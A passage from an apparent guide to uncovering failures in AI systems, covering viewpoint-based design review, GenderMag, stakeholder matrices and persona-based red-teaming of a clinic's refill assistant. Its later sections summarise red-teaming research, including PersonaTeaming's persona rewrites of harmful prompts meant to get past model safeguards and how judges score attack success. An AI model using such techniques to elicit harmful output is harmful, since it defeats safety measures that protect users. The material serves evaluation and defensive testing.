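Accurate role-play doesn't help if the people in charge don't believe it. Armstrong, citing a history of the Vietnam War, recounts that senior American officers used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. In New Zealand, the government split up its remaining electricity generator in 1999. Executives of a private power company, Contact Energy, played the managers of the generating companies to learn how they would behave in the wholesale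 market after the split. According to Green, the players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the result. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

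## Reviewing a design from assigned viewpoints

In viewpoint-based review, each reviewer reads the design on behalf of one stakeholder and answers questions written for that viewpoint, without acting the part. A reviewer assigned the clinic nurse's viewpoint only has to work out what she would need from the document to do her job. The reviewer doesn't have to guess how she feels, which Eyal and colleagues' experiments suggest a reviewer would do poorly.

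### What a reviewer does

The best-documented form is perspective-based reading, which software engineers use to review requirements documents, written before a program is built to state what it must do. Basili, Green and colleagues describe reviewing from the viewpoints of a tester, a designer and a user in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. Each reviewer uses the document to produce something their assigned stakeholder would make. Reviewers taking the tester's viewpoint write tests, those taking the designer's sketch a design, and those taking the user's draft a manual.

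The tester's reader writes at least one test for every requirement and answers five questions along the way:

1. Does the document give enough information to identify what to test and what would count as passing?
2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Will the test give the correct value in the correct units?
4. Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently, and would that change the test?
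5. Does the requirement make sense, given what the reader knows about the application?

Having to write something based on a design, such as a test, exposes gaps that are easy to miss when reading. Most people would accept the sentence "The assistant passes refill requests to the nurse promptly", but someone writing a test for it has to ask how many hours "promptly" allows, and whether the hours between Friday evening and Monday morning count.

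The clinic could assign three readers the viewpoints of the nurse, a patient and the pharmacist. The first would write the nurse's routine for the refill queue, the second a one-page guide for patients, and the third instructions for the pharmacy counter. While writing "If the dose on an approval looks wrong, phone...", the third reader finds that the design doesn't say whom to phone. That leads to a failure mode nobody has listed yet: "The nurse approves the wrong dose late on Friday, and the pharmacist can't reach anyone to correct it until Monday."

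### Why different viewpoints should overlap less

Suppose a design has 30 faults, 15 obvious and 15 obscure. Each of three reviewers has a 55 per cent chance of noticing any given obvious fault and a 5 per cent chance of noticing any given obscure one. Each will find about nine faults, but mostly the same ones, so together they will find only about 16.

Now suppose the 30 faults fall into three groups of ten, one for each viewpoint. Each reviewer finds 60 per cent of the faults in their own group and 15 per cent of the others, which is still nine faults (6 + 3). But the chance that all three reviewers miss a given fault is now only 0.4 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 29 per cent, so the team finds about 21 faults.

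The reviewers found the five extra faults because the viewpoints moved their attention away from the conspicuous ones. If they had instead noticed faults at random, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding each fault, together they would have found about 20 without any viewpoints. The method therefore helps only if undirected reviewers tend to notice the same faults and the viewpoints lead them to different ones.

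### Experiments on requirements documents

Basili and colleagues tested the method on professional software developers at a NASA laboratory, 12 in November 1994 and 14 in June 1995. The developers first reviewed two documents in their usual way, looking for the kinds of problems the laboratory had learned to expect. Two days later, each developer learned one of the three viewpoints and used it to review two other documents. Two of the documents were general, describing a cash machine and a parking garage, and two came from NASA's work on flight dynamics. Each document contained 15 to 29 planted faults, and the people who marked the reviews didn't know which method each reviewer had used.

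The developers worked alone. The researchers then combined the developers' results for every possible team of three and averaged the share of faults the teams found.

| Documents | Usual method | One reviewer per viewpoint | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1994 | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| NASA, 1994 | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| General, 1995 | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| NASA, 1995 | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

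The researchers treated the 1994 run as a pilot. For 1995 they shortened the NASA documents, added training and moved everyone from their desks to a classroom, so the later figures deserve more weight. But in both years everyone used their usual method first and the viewpoints second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A control group that used its usual method on both days would have shown whether it did. The researchers decided against one because developers' time was expensive and the volunteers expected to learn something.

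On the general documents in 1995, individual reviewers found 32 per cent of the faults with an assigned viewpoint and 25 per cent without one, so the division of labour doesn't seem to be the only reason the technique helped. Basili and colleagues hadn't expected individuals to improve, since a reader with a narrow task has no obvious reason to find more faults overall. Perhaps writing tests or a manual made people read more carefully.

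The gain was smaller on NASA's own documents, where several developers were tempted to return to their old habits. "I reverted to what I normally do," one said. In 1995, readers from all three viewpoints found the same eight of the 15 faults in one NASA document, but only five of the same 23 faults for the cash machine. An AI team reviewing its own product is in much the same position as those developers, so it may need an outside reviewer, or at least a facilitator who checks that people have written the test or the manual.

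Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested the assumption behind the method. They divided 30 students in the fourth year of a master's programme among the same three viewpoints and gave them the cash machine or the parking garage to review. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they found. They also did not differ significantly in which faults they found (p = 0.65 for the cash machine and 0.91 for the garage). When one group found a fault, the others were generally likely to find it too.

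Regnell and colleagues simulated the experiment with viewpoints that did differ, and concluded that 30 students were enough to detect fairly small differences. But the students had only a short lesson and one practice document, so they may not have properly taken up their viewpoints. The viewpoints may also have been too alike. A designer, a tester and a user all suffer if a requirement is ambiguous, so they have more in common than a pharmacist and a patient's father.

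Regnell and colleagues also summarise nine earlier experiments, including the one at NASA. Eight compared some form of guided reading with a checklist or with unguided reading. Guided reading did better in five, showed no advantage in two and had mixed results in one. Perspective-based reading did well in all three of its comparisons, but each was with unguided reading.

In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, Ciolkowski (2009) pooled the available experiments on requirements documents and found that teams using viewpoints were more effective than teams reading without guidance but less effective than teams with a checklist. He also found strong signs of researcher bias. Much of the apparent benefit of viewpoints may therefore come from giving reviewers any instructions at all, and a team that already has a good checklist might do worse if it switched to viewpoints.

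A new kind of AI system may not have a good checklist. Checklists are based on what earlier inspections found, and people writing one for a clinic's AI assistant have few earlier inspections to draw on. The viewpoint method is worth trying on AI systems because it needs only a list of stakeholders and some idea of their work. But the experiments used cash machines and parking garages, so they can't show whether the method would work better than a mediocre checklist on an AI system.

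In one of the earlier experiments, 48 students used either the original instructions or a more detailed version. The detailed version took longer, produced fewer suspected faults and did not improve the detection rate, so a page of questions is probably enough. In three of the experiments, meetings to merge the reviewers' lists produced no net gain, because the new faults found there only made up for those lost. The clinic could collect the lists in writing instead. It should also allow extra time, since 66 students in another experiment found more faults when using viewpoints but fewer per hour.

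### Inspecting an interface

Zhang, Basili and Shneiderman, in *Perspective-based Usability Inspection*, applied the idea to user interfaces. They chose their viewpoints by asking whether a user knows how to do the task and whether the user has done it correctly. This gave them three viewpoints: a novice who doesn't know how, an expert who does, and anyone who has made an error and needs help with it. These viewpoints were designed to have little in common, unlike those of the designer, tester and user.

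The 24 participants worked for a government organisation that was choosing between two versions of an online form. Twelve used heuristic evaluation, the most popular inspection technique, in which people compare a screen with a list of general principles such as consistency. The other 12 were divided equally among the viewpoints, and each received questions and a procedure. Those assigned the error viewpoint listed the mistakes a user might make at each step, then asked whether the form prevented each mistake, limited its damage, alerted the user to it and helped the user recover.

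| Type of problem | Version | Found with heuristics | Found with the matching viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice use | A | 8.0% | 18.5% |
| Novice use | B | 11.7% | 26.3% |
| Expert use | A | 15.9% | 20.5% |
| Expert use | B | 14.9% | 28.0% |
| Error handling | A | 14.3% | 33.9% |
| Error handling | B | 9.0% | 29.3% |

Assigning an inspector the novice or error viewpoint at least doubled the share of problems of that type that the inspector found. The differences for expert use weren't statistically significant, possibly because the participants were experts and already saw the form that way. If so, a viewpoint helps most when it is very different from the reviewer's own, and developers gain little from being told to think like an experienced user.

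The viewpoint inspectors, when combined on paper into groups of three, found 27.7 per cent of all known problems in version A, compared with 21.8 per cent for the heuristic inspectors. In version B, the figures were 32.8 and 24.1 per cent. Concentrating on part of the form didn't seem to make the viewpoint inspectors miss serious problems. In version A, they found nine major problems that the heuristic inspectors missed, and the heuristic inspectors found none that they missed. In version B, each set of inspectors found four major problems that the other missed.

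Each viewpoint had only four people, and a late schedule change gave the viewpoint group three cognitive researchers and the heuristic group only one, which may explain part of the difference. Basili also worked on both this study and the one at NASA, so Ciolkowski's warning about researcher bias is relevant here. Still, the results suggest that viewpoints can lead reviewers to different problems if the viewpoints' concerns barely overlap. In version B, the viewpoint inspectors found 49 problems, only six of them from all three viewpoints and 15 from the novice's alone.

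In an earlier study described by Zhang and colleagues, people examined a telephone voice interface from ten viewpoints, including those of a Freudian, a worried mother and a spoiled child. The results were promising, but the account of the study didn't include the reasons for choosing those viewpoints. The clinic would probably do better to adapt the two questions and assign each of three readers a different viewpoint: a patient who has never used the assistant, one who uses it every month, and one who has just asked for the wrong medicine.

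### How much reviewers differ anyway

Reviewers list different problems even when they all have the same instructions, so not every difference between their lists comes from the assigned viewpoints. *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviews 11 studies of three common ways to evaluate an interface, including watching users think aloud as they work. It reports that the average agreement between two people who evaluated the same system by the same method ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. People disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones, and neither experience nor a strict procedure removed the disagreement.

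In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same four videotaped sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems in total, of which 20 per cent were found by all four evaluators and 46 per cent were each found by only one. If every problem had been equally easy to notice, and the evaluators equally good and independent, a 20 per cent share found by all four would imply that only about 10 per cent were found by just one. The real figures suggest that there are some problems almost everybody notices and others that few people do. Dividing up the viewpoints should help in this situation.

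In *What you get is what you see* (2014), Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals, who watched recordings of five users. Nine analysed moderated sessions and ten analysed unmoderated ones. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems their group found. Of the problems that several people reported, 24 to 30 per cent were critical in one person's opinion and minor in another's.

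Some of this disagreement may only reflect how finely each person divides up the problems, which also affects the length of an FMEA list. But even if true agreement is higher than these figures suggest, a single reviewer's report is a poor guide to what is wrong with a system. *The evaluator effect* recommends using several evaluators as the simplest remedy. To find out whether viewpoints add anything, a team has to compare three reviewers who have viewpoints with three who don't, as both Basili's and Zhang's experiments did. If it compares three reviewers who have viewpoints with only one reviewer, most of the difference will probably come from the extra people.

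### GenderMag, a walkthrough with a persona

GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) gives reviewers a fuller description of a person than the short labels above, such as "novice", and takes them through the system one step at a time. It is based on five ways people differ when they solve problems with technology: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, reasons for using technology, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they learn by following a process or by tinkering.

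Three personas represent these differences. Abi avoids risk, is less confident with computers than her peers, reads everything first and uses technology to get tasks done. Tim takes risks, enjoys technology for its own sake and learns by trying things. Pat falls between them. Abi's traits are statistically more common among women and Tim's among men, but *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) stresses that reviewers work only from the problem-solving styles, not anyone's gender. According to *Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software* (2019), developers who don't use the method tend to design for Tim and often overlook Abi.

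*How to Debug Inclusivity Bugs?* (2022) describes the procedure. The team picks a task and lists the steps it hopes the user will take. For each step, it writes down whether the persona would have the intended goal, take the intended action, and then know that she had done the right thing, and why. Any "no" is a possible bug. If the reason involves one of the five traits, the bug counts as an inclusivity bug, because it will affect people with that trait more than others.

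Suppose the clinic takes Abi through a refill. She types her request, and the assistant replies, "Thank you, I've passed this on." She probably wouldn't know whether she had done the right thing, because the reply doesn't name the medicine or say when anyone will read her request. Someone who dislikes risk might ration her remaining tablets over the weekend in case the request has been lost. Tim wants to see what the assistant can do, so he asks for a medicine he doesn't need and assumes he can cancel it later. The team then has to check whether patients can withdraw a request once the nurse has it.

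*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) follows three teams that used GenderMag on their own AI products. The products were a board game that explained its AI's moves, a tool that warned grape growers about frost, and an irrigation scheduler. The researchers looked for problems in what an AI system shows its users, rather than biases in its data or algorithms. For example, the frost tool plotted the temperature that would damage a crop against the forecast, and a farmer with little mathematical training might not be able to tell from the chart whether to pay for protection.

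The teams found 83 instances of six types of problem, and their fixes covered 47. These figures show that ordinary development teams can use the method on AI products and will act on much of what it finds, but they don't measure how many of the 83 would have troubled a real user. GenderMag counts a bug whenever the reviewers decide that the system fails to support one of the personas, so the method can't easily produce a false alarm by its own standard.

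User tests can check the reviewers' judgement independently. Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which Hamid and others gave people an AI-powered game, in the version from either before or after a GenderMag review. The later version was more inclusive, both for people with different problem-solving styles and for men and women. At least some of the changes therefore addressed real difficulties, although an ordinary usability review might have led to some of them too.

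### The stakeholder matrix

A stakeholder matrix shows how a few possible system misbehaviours would affect everyone involved, whereas a walkthrough follows one person through many steps. The rows are stakeholders, the columns are misbehaviours, and each cell describes the harm that the misbehaviour would do to that stakeholder. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali explain in *ECHO* that the format, also known as an ethical matrix, was originally used to assess biotechnology in food production. They stress the importance of "passive" stakeholders, who neither build nor operate the system but may suffer most from it.

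A small matrix for the clinic's assistant might look like this.

| | Files a message about chest pain as a routine refill | Sends a reminder to a shared phone | Files a repeated request as a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | Waits all weekend for help | Loses her privacy, and may avoid the clinic | Gets two supplies and may take both |
| **Relative who writes for her** | Thinks a nurse has read the message, so doesn't call an ambulance | Learns something they weren't meant to know | Can't tell which request the clinic answered |
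| **Nurse** | Gets the blame for a message she hadn't opened | Has to deal with a complaint about a message she never saw | Loses time and starts to skim |
| **Pharmacist** | Supplies the tablets without knowing about the pain | Nothing obvious | Can't tell whether the second approval is a mistake |

The patient's row is fairly easy to fill in, because the team was thinking about patients when it chose the columns. The relative's row is more useful. A son who sends the message about his mother's chest pain may assume from the assistant's polite reply that a professional has seen it. He might then call an ambulance later than he would have if the assistant had not answered. This failure mode needs a different fix from the original one. The developers might not be able to make the assistant recognise every emergency, but they can change every reply to say that no one has read the message yet.

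The pharmacist's row suggests a safeguard as well as a harm. She is the last person who could notice a duplicate, so the clinic might give her a way to check for one.

A serious limitation of the matrix is that somebody has to think of the columns. The clinic's developers didn't know about shared phones, so they would have left that column out, and the grid would have looked just as complete. A matrix is therefore better for tracing the consequences of known problems than for finding unknown ones. Adding a blank column might help a little, if the team asks each stakeholder to name something the assistant could do to them that isn't already listed.

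### Filling the matrix with a language model or a crowd

Even a small matrix takes time, and a large one has hundreds of cells, so several tools give some of the work to a language model. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a paper on a tool that matches new products with past incidents, describes two of them. AHA! starts from a description of how someone plans to use an AI system and generates examples of harm to particular stakeholders. Its developers, Buçinca and colleagues, combined a language model with crowd workers, who read short scenarios about the system misbehaving and described what might follow. Farsight is used earlier, while a developer is still writing the prompt for a new application. It looks for incident reports that resemble the prompt and suggests uses, stakeholders and harms, which the developer can explore and edit.

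Both tools make vague worries more concrete, which helps because an example of harm to a specific kind of person is easier to turn into a test than a general warning about fairness. But users may find a generated list helpful even if it mostly repeats what they would have written, so their approval doesn't show that either tool finds overlooked failures.

ECHO fills in the whole matrix. Its columns are five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system as people collect data, design, evaluate and deploy it. For example, representation bias means that the training data leave some groups out, and deployment bias means that people use the system in a setting it wasn't designed for. Tantalaki and colleagues tried the method on two applications, diagnosing disease and hiring staff. It has four steps:

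1. GPT-4 proposes a list of stakeholders, and the researchers cut it to four for each application.
2. GPT-4 drafts a short scenario for every combination of stakeholder and bias, 40 in all, addressed to the reader as "you".
3. People read the scenarios and choose up to two harms for each from a fixed list, which includes loss of opportunity, extra work and feeling alienated. GPT-4 answers the same questions.
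4. Any harm that at least half of them chose goes into the cell. If none reaches half, the most popular goes in.

The participants were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and other technical subjects. Each attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm, then judged two scenarios. In the scenario where a poorly fitted model made the diagnosis, 80 per cent of answers for the patient included damage to health and well-being. For groups of patients, the students mostly chose stereotyping. In hiring, they tended to choose lost opportunities for applicants.

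Tantalaki and colleagues then tested whether the choice of harms depended on the kind of bias. They found strong evidence that it did for one of the eight combinations of stakeholder and application, groups of patients (p = 0.001). Four others passed only a relaxed threshold of 0.10, which the researchers chose for exploratory work and describe as tentative. About one of eight tests would be expected to pass that threshold by chance.

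They regard the patterns as plausible because the answers varied sensibly between scenarios and agreed with earlier research. This is a reasonable way to check that students understood the task, but a poor way to measure whether they found anything new. If success means matching what researchers already believe, a harm they had overlooked would look like a mistake. The students also had to choose from the list, so they couldn't have reported a harm that wasn't on it.

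Some answers also suggest that people don't stay in their assigned viewpoint. When the stakeholder was a healthcare institution, the most common harm for four of the five biases was "diminished health and well-being". Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to the institution's reputation. But an institution has no health, and the students seem at least as likely to have still been thinking about its patients. A free-text question, such as "What would you have to do the next morning?", might have kept them closer to the institution's viewpoint.

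The majority rule is also badly suited to finding overlooked failures. Each scenario received about 16 responses. If three people with unusual experience notice a harm that the other 13 miss, the rule removes it from the short version of the matrix. ECHO produces a full version too, which lists every answer and its frequency. Tantalaki and colleagues note that rarely chosen harms can still be severe, so a safety team should start with the full version and read the least common answers first.

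### Language models as stand-ins for stakeholders

Tantalaki and colleagues argue against relying on a language model to answer as the patient, nurse or pharmacist instead of asking the crowd. Using a model would be simpler, but they argue that it lacks a stakeholder's lived experience and misses details of the context. Its answers may also depend on which model a team uses and how it words the prompt. The students had a similar weakness, since few had worked for a hospital, and Tantalaki and colleagues accept that the results show lay people's perceptions and not first-hand accounts.

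ECHO put the same questions to GPT-4 and the students, but it pooled their answers and left a comparison between them for future work. Agreement between the two would have had limited value anyway, because both were guessing about someone else. A more useful test would put the same questions to a model and to working nurses, then compare any differing answers with what happens on the ward.

Anderson and colleagues cite a tool by Bisante and colleagues that uses GPT to do usability walkthroughs. Expert evaluators agreed with 116 (91 per cent) of the 128 problems it reported. This suggests few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many problems the tool missed or whether the experts would have found the same ones unaided.

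Missing viewpoints are harder to notice than bad answers. In ECHO, the same model helped to choose the stakeholders, write the scenarios and judge the harms, so anyone left out at the first step was also missing from the later ones. The final list for disease diagnosis had patients, marginalised groups of patients, developers and the healthcare institution, but no doctor. The researchers had shortened the model's list, and a team in a hurry could easily do the same.

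The clinic can test a stand-in with little effort before trusting it. It could give a model the design document and ask what would go wrong for the nurse, and separately ask the nurse herself. Suppose she names ten problems that the team confirms, and the model has listed six of them. Its recall against her list is 60 per cent, and the team can tell from the four it missed what kind of knowledge it lacks. If all four concern how the clinic really runs, such as who opens the refill queue and when, the team can add those facts to the prompt for the next review. The team will still have to ask the pharmacist about the problems she would face.

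## Testing a model through personas

In persona testing, a developer writes a message as a patient, sends it to the clinic's running assistant and reads the reply. A developer who only reviews the design as a patient has to predict how the assistant would handle that message. If the assistant files a report of chest pain as a routine refill during a test, the transcript shows that this failure can happen.

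Persona tests need a working system, so they happen later than exercises on paper, and by then some decisions are hard to reverse. A transcript also proves only that a failure is possible. How often real patients would encounter it depends on how many of them write like the persona, which the test doesn't measure.

### How to run a persona test

A team first needs personas who would write differently from its developers. Deng and colleagues advise describing what a person does and their circumstances, and avoiding generalizations about their group. They also suggest that companies reuse profiles from earlier user research. The clinic might choose a woman of 58 who cleans offices at night. She writes from her phone at four in the morning, dislikes making a fuss and leaves whatever worries her most until the end. A tester would learn much less from a bare list of her age, ethnicity and income,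 and a language model given only those labels might well stereotype her.

The team can turn the persona into messages by rewriting a set of starting prompts as she would put them. This is quick and lets the team compare several personas on the same requests. A tester or a language model can also hold a whole conversation in character. Suppose the assistant tells the woman to call an ambulance for her chest pain, and she answers that it's probably nothing. The assistant may then drop its warning and go back to discussing her tablets, a failure that no single message could reveal.

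Before reading the replies, the team should write down what counts as a failure, for example any reply to a message about chest pain that doesn't tell the patient to get urgent help. It should also send each message more than once, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If the assistant mishandles a message one time in 20, sending it 20 times still has about a 36 per cent chance of missing the problem.

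Sending the same request in neutral wording helps show what the persona contributed. If the assistant also ignores chest pain in a plainly worded message, the fault has little to do with how the woman writes, though imagining her may still have given the team the idea for the test.

The last step is to group the failures. Suppose the clinic collects 300 replies and judges 45 of them unsafe, an attack success rate of 15 per cent. The team finds three failure modes: 38 replies miss a symptom mentioned after the request, five drop a warning when the patient plays it down, and two send medical details to the wrong member of a family. If the developers fix only the most common one, the rate falls to about 2 per cent (7 of 300), but the other two failure modes remain.

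### PersonaTeaming

Deng and colleagues' PersonaTeaming automates the first three of these steps. It extends RainbowPlus, an existing tool in which a language model rewrites harmful starting prompts to fit a risk category, such as inciting discrimination, and an attack style, such as misspelling. PersonaTeaming adds a persona to the instructions for the rewrite. Users can supply their own persona or let the tool generate one in a loop:

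1. A language model reads the starting prompt and invents a persona for it, either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user.
2. A language model scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they suit the prompt. It considers their background, habits and skills, and whether they offer an unusual angle.
3. The tool keeps the persona with the higher score. A tie goes to the new one, which stops the tool from settling on a single favourite.
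4. A language model rewrites the prompt as that persona might put it, the target model replies, and a judge model labels the reply safe or unsafe.

Deng and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They compared RainbowPlus alone with versions that used either four personas they wrote themselves or personas from the loop. The table gives averages over the six target models. The diversity score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the rewritten prompts share fewer words.

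| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist (fixed expert) | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Political strategist (fixed expert) | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother (fixed ordinary user) | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (fixed ordinary user) | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

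Expert personas raised the success rate, and generated ordinary users gave the most varied prompts. Only the generated experts clearly improved on the baseline on both measures. The two fixed ordinary users had lower success rates than RainbowPlus with no persona. Deng and colleagues suggest that success comes from explicit motives. An expert's description includes a goal and the skills to pursue it. Details such as a job or a family add new vocabulary and settings but don't make a prompt more likely to get past a model's safeguards.

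The historical revisionist, the persona with the highest success rate, may have raised the rate largely by using a known technique more often. It moves harmful requests into earlier periods, and RainbowPlus already had historical scenarios among its attack styles. The words that distinguished RainbowPlus's successful prompts from its failed ones were also mostly historical.

Varied wording is also a poor sign that prompts test different failures. "I need my tablets and my chest hurts" and "Dad's out of pills, been feeling tight since breakfast" share hardly any words but test the same failure mode.

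*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported a gain in success rate of up to 144 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in 2026. Both figures come from using the historical revisionist persona, but they aren't comparable. The 2025 experiment tested only GPT-4o, which also rewrote the prompts and judged the replies. RainbowPlus alone succeeded only 11 per cent of the time in that experiment, so a rise to 28 per cent is very large relative to the baseline. In percentage points, the gain was about 17 in 2025 and 10 in 2026.

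Testing only one target model can change whether personas appear to beat the baseline, as well as by how much. In the 2025 experiment, the two fixed ordinary-user personas scored 13 per cent each, slightly above the baseline, but across six models they scored below it. The 2025 experiment also tested generated personas without RainbowPlus's risk categories and attack styles. The generated experts still beat the baseline, at 16 per cent, while the generated ordinary users scored 8 per cent.

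The most important limit for finding overlooked failures is the source of the starting prompts. Deng and colleagues took up to 150 of them from HarmBench, a published collection of harmful requests. A persona could find a new route to a listed harm but was unlikely to find an unlisted one. The refill request that mentions chest pain would never have come up, because it isn't a harmful request. The design also puts ordinary users at a disadvantage. A yoga instructor who rewrites a request for help with a crime is no longer behaving like most yoga instructors, so her low success rate is weak evidence of the failures she would meet in everyday use.

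The six target models are also old. The ordinary users' prompts worked better on the smaller models than on the more robust ones, so they might work even less often on current models.

### What an attack success rate measures

GPT-4o classified the replies in these experiments as safe or unsafe, and another judge might have classified some differently. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated judges label the same 1,040 replies from two models under one type of attack. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge and the model. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found rates of 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 per cent for the other.

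All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies, nearly all of them obvious failures of the attack. They split on the other 112, including 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes. The older model looked more vulnerable in one judge's figures and the newer one in another's, partly because the second judge flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of harm. The simplest judges count any reply without a refusal as harmful, while others count only replies that could plausibly hurt someone. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Neither kind of judge would suit the clinic. A judge that checks for refusals would mark every normal reply from the assistant as a failure, and one that checks for dangerous text would probably pass "Thank you, I've sent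 your refill request to the nurse", which is harmful because of what it leaves out.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how a judge's errors distort comparisons. The success rate that a judge reports is, on average:

(share of unsafe replies it catches × true rate) + (share of safe replies it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models both give unsafe replies half the time. For the first model, the judge catches 76 per cent of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of safe ones, so it reports an unsafe reply rate of 46 per cent. For the second, the judge catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, so it reports 60 per cent. The first model appears much safer, even though the judge is right about 80 per cent of replies from each model.

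Scores can also differ because the judge makes different errors with different attack methods. If GPT-4o, the judge, were slightly more likely to flag replies to stories than replies to direct questions, that could explain the whole difference between the generated ordinary users (0.160) and the baseline (0.153). It is less likely to explain the experts' larger gains. Checking a sample of the replies by hand would show whether this bias exists. Deng and colleagues listed human annotation as future work in 2025.

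Repetition can distort a comparison too. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries with each prompt and the other had one. The reported success rates were 89 and 31 per cent. A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered prompts to an older model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies more random, 83 per cent worked at least once. Repeating a test is a good way to find rare failures, but two methods' success rates are comparable only if both had the same number of tries.

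They also found that some supposedly harmful prompts were harmless. One published set included ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not at all for two.

None of this matters much to a team that only wants to find out what can go wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof", finding examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. A transcript in which the clinic's assistant ignores chest pain is worth acting on whatever the success rate.

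### Whether it matters who the tester is

In 2026, Deng and colleagues also built an interface that lets people write their own personas and edit the resulting prompts. They tried it with 11 people who test AI systems for a living. All but one wrote a persona based on themselves, usually with details such as their hobbies, job or home town. When they wrote about someone else, they tended to invent someone with special skills, such as a spy.

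The practitioners were more willing to push towards harmful content when a fictional character was asking for it than when they wrote in the first person. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. A team that wants its testers to press hard could therefore ask them to write as somebody else, though Deng and colleagues warn that this distance may also take the prompts further from what real users experience. Restraint would do little harm at the clinic, where the worst failure so far came from a patient asking politely for tablets.

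All 11 practitioners said the tool had taken their personas in directions they wouldn't have thought of. But one said that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it speaking. The practitioners who kept editing the tool's prompts had more successful attacks (r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). With 11 people, these figures are only suggestive, and each extra edit also gave a practitioner another chance to succeed.

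The study can't show that personas worked better than other methods. Participants all spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, then ten using risk categories and attack styles, then 30 using personas. They therefore had more practice and three times as long when they used personas.

If personas sound like outsiders, a team might do better to recruit members of the group the personas represent. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea to elicit prejudiced responses about people like them from a chatbot. Many Koreans look down on universities outside the Seoul area, and employers may treat their graduates as less able. Working for 45 minutes each, the participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16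 unsuccessful.

The participants drew on their own lives for the scenarios. One, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in some districts wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to play such a parent after an interview. A developer from a leading university might never have thought of that conversation. But the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how many of the 52 successes depended on experience. The participants also decided for themselves what counted as a success. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes, perhaps because they were better at provoking it or noticed more of it in the same replies.

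Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical professionals who joined red teams for healthcare AI found critical clinical risks that the technical teams had overlooked. In another study they cite, people from a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A tester's background can therefore affect both which failures they provoke and which they recognise. Wan and colleagues had trouble recognising failures when they labelled replies. Someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. If the clinic's developers both write the messages and judge the replies, they could provoke a dangerous error about a medicine and not notice it.

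Recruiting the people most at risk can distress them, which using personas avoids. Kim's participants reported much more distress after the session than before it, and thought less well of their group's standing, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers were worried enough about five participants' reactions to recommend follow-up support. This happened even though they had screened out seven applicants who seemed vulnerable, let people stop at any time, and provided a break and a debriefing. Most participants still wanted more than 45 minutes, and many valued the chance to protect others like them.

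A tester's instructions can matter as well as who the tester is. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then gave a language model 45 versions of real instructions, kept everything else the same, and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples of harm also did better, while those that explicitly defined the harm did worse.

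The tester in that experiment was always a language model, so people may respond differently. But a persona is itself a long instruction. If it beats a one-line prompt, some of the improvement may come from the extra length or the examples, not from taking anyone's perspective. A fair trial would compare the persona with an equally long and detailed instruction that describes no one, which PersonaTeaming did not do. Feffer and colleagues also point out that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. Asking the same nurse to "find a privacy leak" and to "use this as you would on a Monday" would probably produce different lists of problems.

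### Posing as people in distress

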